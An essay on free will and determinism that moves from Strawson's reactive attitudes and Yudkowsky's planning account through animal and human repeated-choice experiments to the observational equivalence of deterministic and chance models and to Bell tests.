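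Believing in determinism might still lead us to take the objective attitude towards everybody, all the time. Strawson thinks human beings could not do this. Even if we could, he thinks it would be rational to decide by asking what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant. In a footnote, he says the question of whether it would be rational to take this attitude is "misposed" when people make it depend on determinism.

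Strawson compares our reactive attitudes to our habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. We didn't choose this habit and could not give it up, though we can correct particular mistakes. Likewise, we can criticise particular cases of blame, but he thinks the whole practice neither needs nor permits a justification from outside. According to Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Strawson wants defenders of blame to stop appealing to its useful consequences, and those who think blame is in danger to stop appealing to determinism.

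This explains why people thank a friend without first finding out whether physics is deterministic. If the woman knocks the neighbour off his bicycle, he will want to know whether she saw him and whether she meant to do it. He can investigate both without knowing the state of the world in 1900.

But the argument about abnormality is weak. Although not everybody can be abnormal, we exempt the man with the washing compulsion because he can't stop, not because he is unusual. A virus could give everyone the same compulsion, and an incompatibilist can say that determinism would similarly deprive everyone of an ability that responsibility requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes the underlying worry as whether an action was up to the agent.

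Strawson would answer that we never cite the lack of this ability when we excuse or exempt people. Pereboom's case of a woman whom neuroscientists designed before her birth may be a counterexample. She is neither ignorant nor disturbed, but many people hesitate to blame her when they learn how she came to reason as she does.

The fact that we can't stop resenting people doesn't show that they deserve it either. We can't help seeing the sun move across the sky, though we know that the Earth is turning. The comparison with expecting the future to resemble the past is also imperfect, because people can do without some kinds of blame, while nobody could plan a day without that expectation. Strawson himself says that we can take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, for instance to escape the strains of a relationship.

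### Why the question seems to need an answer

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that showing a question to be meaningless or untestable isn't enough, because people may still feel that it needs an answer. In *Dissolving the Question*, a 2008 blog post, he asked his readers to describe a mental process that would produce the debate about free will, without arguing for or against free will or claiming that the question was ill-posed.

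His own solution, in *Possibility and Could-ness*, begins with a simple planning program that has a starting point, a goal and a list of actions. It works outwards from the starting point, labelling each state its actions can lead to as reachable, until it finds the goal. Suppose it is planning the woman's walk from the church. A right turn gets her to the office in ten minutes, over the bridge, and a left turn gets her there in fifteen, past the station. The program labels both turns as reachable, compares where they lead and selects the right turn.

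Even if the program is completely deterministic and was always going to select the right turn, it can't skip the comparison, because comparing is how it finds its answer. Yudkowsky suggests that human brains plan in a similar way, and that the label "reachable" feels from the inside like "I could do that". When people hear that only one future is physically possible, they take it to mean that every other option should lose that label, which seems to contradict their feeling that they could choose those options.

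John McCarthy had made a similar proposal in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002). He attributed the feeling of free will to a mechanism that computes a choice by treating several actions as possible, although the computation is deterministic.

On this account, "I could have turned left" means, as compatibilists usually say, that I would have turned left if I had wanted to. Yudkowsky also explains why this conditional ability might feel unconditional.

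*The Ultimate Source* applies the same method to the idea, central to Kane's theory, that a free person must be the ultimate source of what she does. The woman wants to be on time, but she would be late if she had to save a drowning child. She can imagine overriding any one of her motives, so she may conclude that something beyond all of them makes the decision. Yudkowsky thinks this is a mistake, because her motives may settle the decision together even if none of them settles it alone.

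In *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky makes a point like Balaguer's about the baseball. He says that asking whether a person or physics determines what she does is like asking whether your hand or your fingers picked up a cup. He also argues that control requires at least some determinism, since nobody could carry out a plan amid chaos. Strictly, control requires only reliability, because a darts player whose throws contain a small random error still has a good deal of control over where they land.

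His account of planning is a hypothesis about human psychology, supported by an analogy to software rather than by experiments on people. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show that our decisions are determined, because a brain that settled some choices by chance could label its options in the same way. A reader of *Thou Art Physics* made this objection, suggesting that people might feel free because they are complex indeterministic machines. Explaining why people hold a belief also doesn't show that it is false, since scientists can explain why people looking at a tree believe there is a tree there.

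Yudkowsky takes the feeling of freedom to mean that several actions are open to him if he wants them, that he doesn't yet know which he will take, and that he is judging them by his own emotions and morals. In this sense, the feeling is usually accurate. Libertarians about free will accept that people are often in this situation, but they still want to know whether anything determines which action a person takes.

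The account doesn't settle who deserves blame either, since two people can agree about how decisions work and disagree about whether anyone should suffer for them. A comment under *Causality and Moral Responsibility* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if an alien had created Lenin, knowing that he would enslave millions, Lenin would still be a jerk. Another reader replied that compatibilists tend to treat such cases, like Pereboom's, differently from ordinary determinism. *Contra Myself on Free Will*, a 2026 post, revisits its author's earlier view that free will is a process of weighing options by one's own reasons and values, and that retributive punishment makes no sense because nobody is the ultimate author of what they do.

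### What people deserve

Sceptics such as Pereboom and Sapolsky think that nobody has the kind of control that would make them deserve to suffer for what they have done, and that practices of blame and punishment should therefore change. In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, Dennett (2017) argues against Harris, another sceptic, that compatibilist free will is enough to justify praise and blame, reward and punishment.

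*Free Will Is Still Undefeated* (2026) summarises the psychologist Rob Henderson's objection to Sapolsky and Harris, which draws on Paul Bloom's work. Henderson argues that every functioning legal system must distinguish accidental from intentional harm. But a sceptic about free will can keep that distinction. A driver who runs down a cyclist on purpose is more likely to do it again than one who skids on ice, and the threat of prison may deter the first driver but could not have stopped the skid.

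Suppose a judge sentences a man to ten years in prison, eight to protect the public and deter others, and two more because he deserves them. A sceptic would remove the two years. Strawson allows that we can reform particular punishments, but only for reasons that belong to the practice of holding people responsible. "He doesn't deserve it, because it wasn't up to him" looks like such a reason, since people already use it to excuse one another. If so, sceptics can ask for reform without first finding a justification for blame from outside the practice.

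Strawson has a good reply, though it partly supports the sceptics. He points out that people who think determinism would make it rational to give up blame have never managed to explain why indeterminism would make it rational to keep blaming. Many sceptics agree that a decision that happened by chance would deserve punishment no more than a determined one. For them, evidence of indeterminism in the brain would not justify the extra two years. It would matter more to a libertarian, who thinks indeterminism is necessary for desert but not sufficient.

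### Can an unanswerable question be important?

Some questions matter even though nobody can answer them. Suppose a man falls from a cliff and dies, and his life insurance covers accidents but not suicide. He left no note, and nobody saw him fall. Whether he jumped is a clear question, and his widow's income depends on it, but there may be no evidence to settle it. A court can still decide the case by applying a rule about who has to prove what.

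Something similar may be true of desert. If nobody can show that the convicted man had the control he would need to deserve his two extra years, it matters who has to prove it. The burden arguably falls on those who want to punish him, just as a prosecutor has to prove that a defendant committed the crime. A defender of the sentence could reply that releasing the man early would wrong his victims if he deserves the time. But criminal courts generally treat punishing an innocent person as a worse mistake than letting a guilty one go. If they applied the same principle to desert, the lack of a test for free will would be a reason to release him after eight years.

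## What repeated trials show in animals and people

The simplest way to look for choice is to put a creature in the same situation many times and see what it does. Consistent behaviour doesn't prove that the creature is following a fixed pattern, and varied behaviour doesn't prove that it is choosing, although people have drawn both conclusions from experiments on animals.

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow to feed her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. According to a well-known story, if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. She does this every time the experimenter moves the cricket and never pulls it straight in, so the check seems to be a mindless routine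 rather than a sensible precaution.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced this back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 moving one wasp's cricket 40 times with the same result. The engineer Wooldridge retold the story in a 1963 book about the brain, without mentioning Fabre. Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent. Dennett used the story for 30 years, and in *Elbow Room* (1984) he discussed the fear that people are sphexish too, only less obviously.

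Fabre's results were mixed. Every wasp he tried in the first colony kept to the routine. But in a second colony, a wasp of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbours did the same sooner or later. The next day, in another place, he found wasps that kept to the routine every time. He decided that wasps that kept to the routine were the rule and the others the exception, but didn't say why. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham then tried the test on another species, and their wasp broke the routine after a few trials. Wooldridge's probable source described their result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left the Peckhams' result out.

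Keijzer also found later versions of the experiment by Baerends, Teschner and Brockmann, some of them with wasps that hunt caterpillars or grasshoppers.

| Observer | Wasps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex*, first colony | One wasp repeated the routine 40 times |
| Fabre, 1879 | Same species, second colony | Wasps broke the routine, the first after two or three repeats |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Broke it after 4, 4 and 7 repeats on different days |
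| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before breaking it |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than 3 or 4 repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 great golden diggers | 12 repeated it all 15 times, 10 broke it, 9 gave up or did not finish |

### What 40 repeats establish

Suppose a wasp has the same chance *p* of departing from her routine on every trial, whatever she did before. She will then repeat the routine 40 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>40</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 7.2 per cent. So after 40 identical trials, an observer can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is no higher than about 7.2 per cent. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of trials, gives 7.5 per cent.

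Fabre's famous run of 40 trials without a deviation is weak evidence of rigidity. In Brockmann's experiment, 22 wasps either finished all 15 trials or broke the routine. Ten broke it, which is roughly what would happen if each had a 4 per cent chance of doing so on every trial. A wasp with that chance would still go through 40 trials without a deviation about one time in five. Fabre's wasp belonged to a different species, but his 40 trials don't show that she was any more rigid than Brockmann's.

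The assumption behind the calculation is also doubtful. The Peckhams' wasp always repeated the routine at least four times before she broke it, so her chance of breaking it probably rose as the trials went on. Another wasp might spend a whole afternoon in a state that makes her repeat herself, and 40 trials that afternoon would then be closer to one observation than to 40. The limit also applies only to the wasp that Fabre tested. His second colony showed that it would have been a poor guide to others of her species.

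A creature that never deviated might still have had a choice, just as an honest person might hand in 40 wallets in a row. Repetition is evidence against control only if the creature had a good reason to do something else and could notice that reason. The wasp may not have had one. Teschner pointed out that some wasps go into the burrow to turn round, so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly useful, because prey that a wasp pulls in backwards easily gets stuck. Going in again after the prey has moved may therefore be a good policy outside experiments.

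Changing something that matters to the wasp's goal is more informative. Baerends and his wife did this with *Ammophila adriaansei*, which looks after several nests at once and visits each one before bringing it more caterpillars. They replaced real nests with plaster ones so they could count and change the caterpillars inside. The wasp brought more or less depending on what she had found on her visit, sometimes a day earlier. A fixed rule could produce this too, but it would have to track what the larva needs. This is some evidence that a goal controls the behaviour, which Fabre's experiment could not have provided because he only ever moved the cricket.

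### Testing the same flies again

Variation in fruit flies' behaviour can look like choice. In the 1960s, the biologist Seymour Benzer noticed that when he put flies at one end of a tube and a light at the other, most but not all ran to the light. When he separated the runners from the rest and retested both groups, the same percentage of each group ran. Brembs quotes Benzer's conclusion that "an individual fly will make its own decision".

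Quinn, Harris and Benzer (1974), in *Conditioned Behavior in Drosophila melanogaster*, found the same pattern in learned behaviour. They exposed flies to two odours and paired one with an electric shock. Most of the flies later avoided that odour. The experimenters then retested the flies that had avoided it and those that had not, and about the same share of each group avoided it this time. They concluded that all the flies were equally likely to show what they had learned.

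These results rule out the idea that some flies always run to the light and the rest never do, but flies may still differ in how often they run. Suppose that half of them run 80 per cent of the time and the other half 60 per cent, for an average of 70 per cent. About 71 per cent of the flies that run in the first test will run in the second, compared with 67 per cent of those that stay behind. An experimenter could easily miss such a small difference, but it is easier to see after several tests. Of the flies that run in all of the first five tests, 76 per cent will run in the sixth, compared with 61 per cent of those that never ran.

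Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, compared two choices with ten. In the first experiment, they gave groups of 80 flies 30 seconds to enter a bright tube or a dark one. About 70 per cent chose the bright tube. Three hours later, the flies that had chosen light and those that had chosen dark each split in about the same proportions as the original groups. After 24 hours, most of the flies that had first chosen dark now chose light, but a smaller share did so than among the flies that had first chosen light.

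The second experiment used an apparatus designed by Benzer that gave each fly five chances to walk towards a light. This sorted the flies into six groups by how many times they had done so, from never to all five. The next day, each group had five more chances. The fewer times the flies in a group had walked towards the light on the first day, the fewer times they did so on the second. Steymans and colleagues concluded that each fly has its own lasting tendency, but that a single test doesn't reveal it because the fly's behaviour also varies from moment to moment.

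Some of that tendency may have little to do with light. In Benzer's apparatus, a fly either walks towards the light or stays where it is, so an inactive fly looks like one that dislikes light. When the experimenters put flies from the six groups in a different arena, those that had rarely gone to the light also covered less ground. But *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila* provides separate evidence of individual preferences. In that experiment, 219 flies, all descended from one wild female, each chose between light and shade 24 times. They differed from one another far more than they would have if every fly had had the same probability of choosing light, and individual differences accounted for an estimated 44 per cent of the variation.

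A fly's odds of choosing light also depend on its condition. Gorostiza, Colomb and Brembs (2016), in *A decision underlies phototaxis in an insect*, temporarily made flies worse at flying and found that their preference for light reversed. *Contrasting Effects of Larval Escitalopram and Serotonin-Synthesis Inhibitor on Adult Phototaxis* reports that flies raised on food containing an antidepressant were less likely to choose light as adults.

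So what seemed to be each fly's own decision was partly due to its individual make-up and to whether it could fly. The variation that remains after allowing for these factors may be due to undiscovered causes or to chance, and Benzer's figures fit either. The reversal in flies that cannot fly properly is better evidence of control than any amount of unexplained variation, because it links the choice to something that could matter to the fly, which may well be safer in the dark if it can't take off.

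### Turning in an empty arena

A fly in a tube might be responding to something the experimenter hasn't noticed, such as a smell or another fly. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, tried to remove anything a fly could respond to. They glued each fly to a small copper hook and hung it in the middle of a white, evenly lit drum, where it could beat its wings but not turn. An instrument measured how hard it tried to turn left or right. Thirteen flies flew for half an hour each with nothing to look at. Two more groups of 13 could rotate the drum by trying to turn. The drum wall had a single black stripe for one group and a uniform pattern for the other.

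The flies in the blank drum kept making sudden attempts to turn. Maye and colleagues wanted to know whether these were noise in a brain that otherwise only responds to its surroundings. They compared the intervals between turns with a series of random models, starting with the simplest.

In the simplest model, a turn is equally likely at every moment. The flies had more long intervals between turns than this model predicts. In the next model, the rate of turning varies at random, which can produce enough long intervals. The order of the intervals doesn't matter in this model, so shuffling them should make no difference. But when the experimenters shuffled the flies' intervals, a measure that depends on their order usually changed, so what a fly did next depended partly on what it had done some time before. A more complex model, in which a chain of random processes drive one another, produces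 some of this dependence on the past, but less than the flies in the blank drum showed.

Finally, they tested whether the behaviour was nonlinear. In a linear process, the same straight-line rule always links what happens now to what happens next. One of the test cases for their method was a nonlinear formula that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself and then by 3.9. It turns 0.1 into 0.351, 0.5 into 0.975 and 0.9 into 0.351. The best straight line through these three results is flat, so it predicts the same next number whatever the present one is. But if the present number is close to 0.5, looking up what followed the last time it was close to 0.5 will give a good prediction.

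To test for nonlinearity, a computer forecasts what a fly will do next from what followed earlier stretches of the record. At first it gives all those stretches equal weight, which amounts to fitting one straight-line rule to the whole record. It then gives more and more weight to the stretches that most resemble the fly's latest behaviour. This improves the forecasts if the process is nonlinear, but not if it is linear with added noise, because then it throws away useful data. For the flies, the change in weighting improved the forecasts slightly when the computer used the intervals between turns. Forecasts were much better overall when it used the continuous record of turning force.

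This is good evidence that the turns are more than random noise added to a simple response. Maye and colleagues also say that their result excludes all models that are essentially random, but they tried only a few such models, and a nonlinear process can contain a lot of chance. The test can also miss existing nonlinearity. They built a computer model from three linked nonlinear formulas, and the test no longer detected any nonlinearity once they had adjusted the model to produce output like a fly's.

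They also write that flies have "genuine spontaneity" and that their results refute behavioural determinism. By this they mean that a fly's surroundings don't fix what it does and that nobody could predict its behaviour exactly. They accept that the process inside the fly may be deterministic, so their results don't refute determinism in the usual philosophical sense. If anything, the order they found in the flies' turns makes the turns look less like chance.

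The experiment also does not show that the flies controlled their turns in pursuit of a goal, since nothing in the blank drum gave them a reason to turn one way or the other. The pattern resembles an efficient way of searching for scattered food, but natural selection could have produced it in flies that do not weigh options.

### A cell that seems to toss a coin

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled organism that has no nerves and usually anchors itself to bits of dead algae. In 1906, the American biologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when he kept squirting an irritating powder at it, it first bent away, then reversed the beating of the tiny hairs around its mouth, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. Other researchers later failed to reproduce this, but they had used a different species that prefers to swim.

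In *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) repeated the experiment with the right species, using tiny plastic beads. All 44 cells that let go had contracted first, and 30 had also bent away or changed the beat of their hairs. Few cells went through the whole sequence in order, but the overall pattern was clear.

The researchers then counted how many cells were still attached after each contraction. The number roughly halved with each one, as it would if every cell tossed a fair coin each time and let go on heads, whatever had happened before.

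The group would also produce this curve if every cell were completely predictable, with half always letting go after one contraction, a quarter after two, an eighth after three and so on. Telling these explanations apart requires testing the same cell repeatedly. Dexter and colleagues followed one cell that let go after ten contractions and later let go again after only two. That counts against a fixed limit, but nobody had squirted beads at the cell the second time. Another cell contracted 20 times after a single squirt and never let go. The chance of that with a fair coin is about one in a million, so a fair coin doesn't describe every cell.

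The results are also harder to interpret because the experimenters decided when to squirt each cell by watching what it did, and because the bead mixture contained a toxic chemical that may have built up around the cell. But even if each cell did have a 50% chance of letting go, this would not make it freer than a cell with a fixed limit, just as chance does not make a radioactive atom free. The order of the responses suggests control more strongly, because the cell tries ways of avoiding the beads that take less effort before it gives up a good feeding place.

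### Asking people twice

*Predictable or Not?* applies the reasoning behind the fly experiments to people. The experimenters asked 105 people in Hong Kong to imagine choosing between a sure gain of HK$240 and a 25 per cent chance of HK$1,000. After an unrelated medical question, the same people chose between a sure HK$30 and an 80 per cent chance of HK$45. (Half the participants, roughly, saw the two money questions in the opposite order.)

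Of the 69 people who took the sure HK$240, 57 per cent also took the sure HK$30, compared with 53 per cent of the 36 who gambled on the HK$1,000. So knowing someone's answer to one question barely helped predict their answer to the other. In a second experiment, 96 people chose between sure losses and risky ones. Their answers were related, but one explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in the other.

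*Predictable or Not?* equates complete determinism with everyone making the same kind of choice both times, but determinism does not imply this, because the two questions were different. The gamble on HK$1,000 is worth HK$250 on average, only 4 per cent more than the sure amount, while the gamble on HK$45 is worth HK$36, 20 per cent more than the sure amount. A cautious person could strictly follow the rule "gamble only if it pays at least 10 per cent more on average" and so refuse the first gamble but take the second.

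The experimenters had a partial answer to this problem. If people differed only in how cautious they were, and one gamble were more tempting than the other, everyone who switched should switch in the same direction. But 30 people took the sure HK$240 and gambled on the HK$45, while 19 did the opposite. So differences in caution can't be the whole explanation. The choices could still come from two fixed tastes, such as a dislike of risk and a fondness for long shots at a big prize, or from a lack of interest in imaginary money.

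*Predictable or Not?* describes unpredictability as necessary for free will but not sufficient. A compatibilist would deny that it is necessary, since choices as predictable as List's drink orders can still be free. People who answered both questions in the same way could also have been choosing freely.

### Why nobody can repeat a choice exactly

*Predictable or Not?* defines free will as requiring that a person could choose differently if she returned to exactly the same moment, as in van Inwagen's replays of Alice. Its experiments test a much weaker condition, because an experimenter can repeat a question but can't return the person to the state she was in when she first heard it.

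One reason is that the first trial changes whoever takes part. People remember their answers, which may be why the experimenters put a medical question between the two questions about money. A wasp that has dragged her cricket back four times is more tired and may have learned something. Waiting for these effects to fade introduces others, because the animal gets older and hungrier. Testing a second animal doesn't help, since even flies descended from the same mother differ in how much they like light.

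Isolating the nervous system doesn't solve the problem either. Brembs describes experiments in which researchers kept a leech's nervous system alive outside its body. When they repeatedly applied the same electrical stimulus, it sometimes produced the nerve signals for swimming and sometimes those for crawling. No unnoticed sight or smell could explain the difference. But the nerve cells were active between stimuli, so they were never in exactly the same state when the next one came. If, as Brembs argues, brains can amplify tiny disturbances, a difference too small for any instrument to detect might change the response from swimming to crawling.

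For the same reason, a change in behaviour can't refute determinism. If the leech's nerves produce swimming on one trial and crawling on the next, a determinist can correctly say that the nerves started from different states. Repetition can't prove determinism either. A creature with an undetermined 99 per cent chance of doing the same thing on each trial would have about a two in three chance of doing it 40 times in a row.

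## Whether observation can tell determinism from chance

Nobody can repeat a choice exactly to test determinism, and a long record of behaviour often cannot settle the question either, because even a very simple fixed rule can produce the same statistics as pure chance.

### A rule that imitates a coin

The doubling map is a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops any whole-number part. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a deterministic sequence, since each number fixes the next. Suppose an observer sees only a letter for each number, L if it is below 1/2 and R otherwise. If the starting number is 0.6875, the first four numbers are 0.6875, 0.375, 0.75 and 0.5, and the observer sees R, L, R, R.

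| Number | Letter the observer sees | Double the number | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6875 | R | 1.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.375 | L | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | R | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | R | 1 | 0 |

In binary, 0.6875 is 0.1011, because it equals 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16. The record R, L, R, R gives these digits if R stands for 1 and L for 0. This works for any starting number, because the first binary digit is 1 if the number is at least 1/2, and doubling moves every digit one place to the left. The observer is therefore reading the starting number one digit at a time.

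The binary digits of 0.6875 end after four places, so the observer will see only L from then on. But a start drawn uniformly at random from the range will almost certainly have digits that never end. Half of all starts give R first, half of those give L second, and so on. The starts that give R, L, R, R run from 0.6875 up to 0.75, which is one sixteenth of the range. Each of the other 15 four-letter records also has a probability of one sixteenth, as with four tosses of a fair coin. The same holds for records of any length, so no statistical test of the letters could distinguish the rule from a coin.

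Suppes (1993) points out in *The Transcendental Character of Determinism* that any error in the observer's estimate of the starting point also grows with each doubling. To predict 40 letters, she would need to know the starting point to within about one part in a trillion, and that precision would not help her predict the 41st.

The starting point doesn't have to be drawn with perfectly even odds, or even by chance, so the chance has not simply moved from the steps to the draw. Werndl's *Determinism and Indeterminism* describes a wheel of fortune painted in narrow white and grey sections of equal size. The speed of the spin determines where the wheel stops, but a tiny change in speed changes the colour, so almost any way of spinning it gives grey about half the time. Similarly, if the starting points for the doubling map favour one part of the range, the early letters will be biased, but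 the later ones will approach even odds as long as the starting points are spread smoothly.

### How far the result extends

The philosopher Charlotte Werndl has studied how often this happens. In *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (2009), she counts two models as observationally equivalent if they allow the same observations and assign the same probability to every sequence of observations.

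Every probabilistic process has a deterministic equivalent in this sense. The equivalent can be constructed by treating the complete list of the process's outcomes, past and future, as a hidden state. At each step, the system moves one place along the list and shows the observer the entry there. Werndl calls this a cheat, because the hidden state already contains the outcomes it is supposed to produce. Hadley's tea-drinking machine, with its wheel cut to match an existing record, works in much the same way. Werndl knew of no proof that every probabilistic process also has a deterministic equivalent that isn't a cheat.

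Many deterministic systems look probabilistic to anyone who can distinguish only a limited number of states. This happens when the system keeps mixing its states, so that no group of them ever turns back into exactly the same group, unless it includes practically none or practically all of the states. At least one observation can then be followed by more than one other, however fine the instruments. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (Werndl, 2011) extends such results to systems that change continuously.

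Werndl points out that the system need not be chaotic. Suppose a pointer turns by the same irrational fraction of a circle each time, and the observer sees only which half of the circle it is in. She can't always tell from one sighting which half it will be in next. This is a weaker case than the doubling map, where no record of past letters helps her predict the next one, because a long enough record of the pointer would let her work out its position and predict nearly every later sighting.

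Suppose a better instrument shows an observer of the doubling map which quarter of the range the number is in. She will notice that a number in the lowest quarter never jumps straight to the highest, so she isn't watching coin tosses. But each quarter still has two equally likely successors, and so does each part if she divides the range into eighths or sixteenths. Her observations always fit a Markov process, in which the present outcome fixes only the odds of the next one.

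Ornstein and Weiss (1991), in *Statistical properties of chaotic systems*, give a general definition on which a Markov process matches a deterministic system to within a given margin if their histories stay closer together than that margin, except with a probability that is also smaller than the margin. Suppes (1999), in *The Noninvariance of Deterministic Causal Models*, applies this definition to the billiard table with a rounded obstacle. For any margin above zero, some Markov process matches the ball's motion.

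These results hold only if the observer's accuracy is finite and the system is a Bernoulli system, which means roughly that it is as thoroughly mixed as repeated throws of a die. Some simple mechanical systems and weather models qualify, but this is usually very hard to prove, and nobody has proved it for a brain. Werndl accepts that the definition of a match needs tightening, because the rare exceptions might come at regular intervals, which an observer could notice. Some systems, including one simple model of temperature, have a match with no exceptions.

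Suppes concludes that no broad body of data could verify that the world is deterministic, and that philosophers make far too much of determinism when they discuss free will. He thinks the marks of free will are setting goals and finding means to achieve them, both of which people can observe. This is close to the view that choice is a form of control. He also says the organisms that do these things are "not caught in a deterministic web", but by his own argument nobody could verify that either.

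### Random numbers from a program

Computers routinely use deterministic rules to imitate chance. A pseudorandom generator is a program that calculates a long, random-looking series of numbers from a starting number, called the seed. Suppes describes a very simple rule, studied by Stephen Wolfram, for a row of cells that are each on or off. If a cell's left neighbour is off, the cell will be on at the next step if it or its right neighbour is on now. If the left neighbour is on, the cell will be on at the next step only if it and its right neighbour are both off now. When only one cell is on at first, its first eight states, including the starting one, are on, on, off, on, on, on, off, off. According to Suppes, the sequences this rule produces pass many tests for randomness.

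"Random" can describe a disorderly record or a process that runs on chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* warns that switching between the two meanings can mislead. Wolfram's rule produces a disorderly record without chance, while a die loaded to land on six nearly every time produces an orderly record even though each roll is a matter of chance.

Unlike the doubling map, a pseudorandom generator has a limited number of starting points, called seeds, so an observer can sometimes identify it by trying them all. Suppose a program that produces a series of heads and tails has 2<sup>32</sup> possible seeds, or about 4 billion, which an ordinary computer can check. If one of them reproduces a record of 64 tosses, the observer has very strong evidence that the program produced it, because a fair coin would match one of the program's possible records only about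 once in 4 billion attempts. If none does, she has ruled out only that program. Generators used in cryptography have far too many seeds to try. So an observer can sometimes confirm that a particular rule is at work, but she can't rule out every possible rule.

### A robot with no dice

An animal's varied behaviour might come from chance or from a fixed rule inside the animal. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors*, showed in simulation how much variety such a rule can produce. Their robots had no task, and no random number generator chose their movements. A small neural network controlled the motors, and a deterministic rule kept adjusting its connections so that recent sensor readings would carry as much information as possible about the next ones. This measure is low for a robot that never moves, because its readings hardly vary,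 and for one that thrashes about, because its recent readings don't predict the next ones.

One robot was a flexible ring with 18 motorised joints, each controlled by a single artificial neuron that had no direct link to the others. When the experimenters kept the connections fixed, the ring hardly got anywhere. When they let the connections change quickly enough, it began to roll. If it met an obstacle, it climbed over or turned back. It stopped travelling as soon as they stopped the connections from changing.

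Martius and colleagues write that the exact source of such variation appears "indecipherable" to an observer, as it does in animals. This is their impression rather than a result from testing observers, and anyone with the program and its full state could calculate the next movement. But the robots show that a creature can, without any internal randomness, behave in varied ways that nobody programmed in detail. The turns of the flies in the blank drum could have a similar source. The robots also show that spontaneous behaviour is weak evidence of choice, since their designers deliberately gave them no goals to pursue.

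### Whether other evidence can decide

If a deterministic model and a probabilistic one fit a record equally well, there may still be good reasons to prefer one of them. Werndl first considers what observers could learn with instruments of unlimited accuracy. If finer observations kept revealing new states, the deterministic model would be better, because a probabilistic model with eight states cannot represent a ninth. If they stopped revealing new states, the probabilistic model would be better. This is right about any two particular models, but nobody can finish an endless series of finer observations, and at each stage someone could replace the failed probabilistic model with a more detailed one.

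Werndl (2011), in *On Choosing Between Deterministic and Indeterministic Models*, uses indirect evidence to choose between the two kinds of model when considering observations that people can actually make. Galileo's theory covers only bodies moving on Earth, but the motions of the planets support it indirectly, because they support Newton's theory, which in turn supports Galileo's. In the same way, the success of similar Newtonian models in describing other systems supports a Newtonian model of a billiard table. A probabilistic model made by blurring the Newtonian one gains no such support, so the deterministic model is preferable even if both make the same predictions about the table.

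This is a good argument for billiard tables, but it doesn't transfer easily to people. We have no well-confirmed deterministic theory of decisions that could support a model of the woman's route, and the successful models of neurons that Northcott describes are probabilistic. Werndl herself allows that a probabilistic model may be preferable if fundamental physics suggests it, and quantum mechanics is the best candidate for a theory that does.

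### What Bell tests add

Bell tests, named after the physicist John Bell, are the strongest experimental challenge to the idea that quantum events have hidden causes. A source sends one particle to each of two distant laboratories. Each laboratory picks measurement 1 or measurement 2 and gets a result of yes or no. We can treat this as a game. If both laboratories picked measurement 2, they score a point when their results differ. Otherwise, they score a point when their results match.

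Suppose each particle carries a fixed answer to each of two measurements, and nothing that happens in one laboratory affects the other. The answers score if they match, except when both laboratories make measurement 2, when they must differ. To score every time, the first particle's answer to measurement 1 would have to match both of the second particle's answers, so those two would be the same. The first particle's answer to measurement 2 would have to match the second's answer to measurement 1, so it would also match the second's answer to measurement 2, from which it must differ. Fixed answers can therefore score for at most three of the four combinations of measurements, which is 75 per cent of the time if the laboratories pick at random. Quantum mechanics allows about 85 per cent, and experimenters have scored well above 75 per cent.

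Adding chance to the particles' answers doesn't help, because switching at random between sets of fixed answers can't do better than the best set. So the experiments count against any account, deterministic or not, that assumes both locality and measurement independence. Locality means that what happens in one laboratory doesn't affect the result in the other. Measurement independence means that the choice of measurements isn't correlated with the particles' hidden state. Without measurement independence, the particles could carry answers suited to the two measurements the laboratories were about to make, and score every time.

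Bohmian mechanics is a deterministic but nonlocal version of quantum mechanics. Particles always have exact positions, and a wave guides each one in a way that can depend on where distant particles are at that moment. The theory makes the same statistical predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics if the starting positions have the right statistical distribution. As with the doubling map, outcomes look random because nobody can know the starting state precisely enough.

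Superdeterminism keeps locality and gives up measurement independence. On this view, the same past fixed both the measurement results and which measurements the laboratories would pick, with exactly the correlation needed to produce the scores. Experimenters have used light that left distant quasars billions of years ago to pick the measurements, and they still scored above 75 per cent. A superdeterminist can reply that the correlation is older still. No experiment could refute this reply, but accepting this kind of explanation would undermine trust in randomised experiments. In a drug trial, for example, a useless drug could seem to work if the shuffle that assigned patients to it were correlated with who was going to recover anyway, and researchers rightly ignore that possibility.

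Bell tests don't depend on the experimenters' free will, although physicists often call one of their assumptions, measurement independence, the "free choice" assumption. A pseudorandom generator in each laboratory could pick the measurements, as long as its output had no correlation with the particles.

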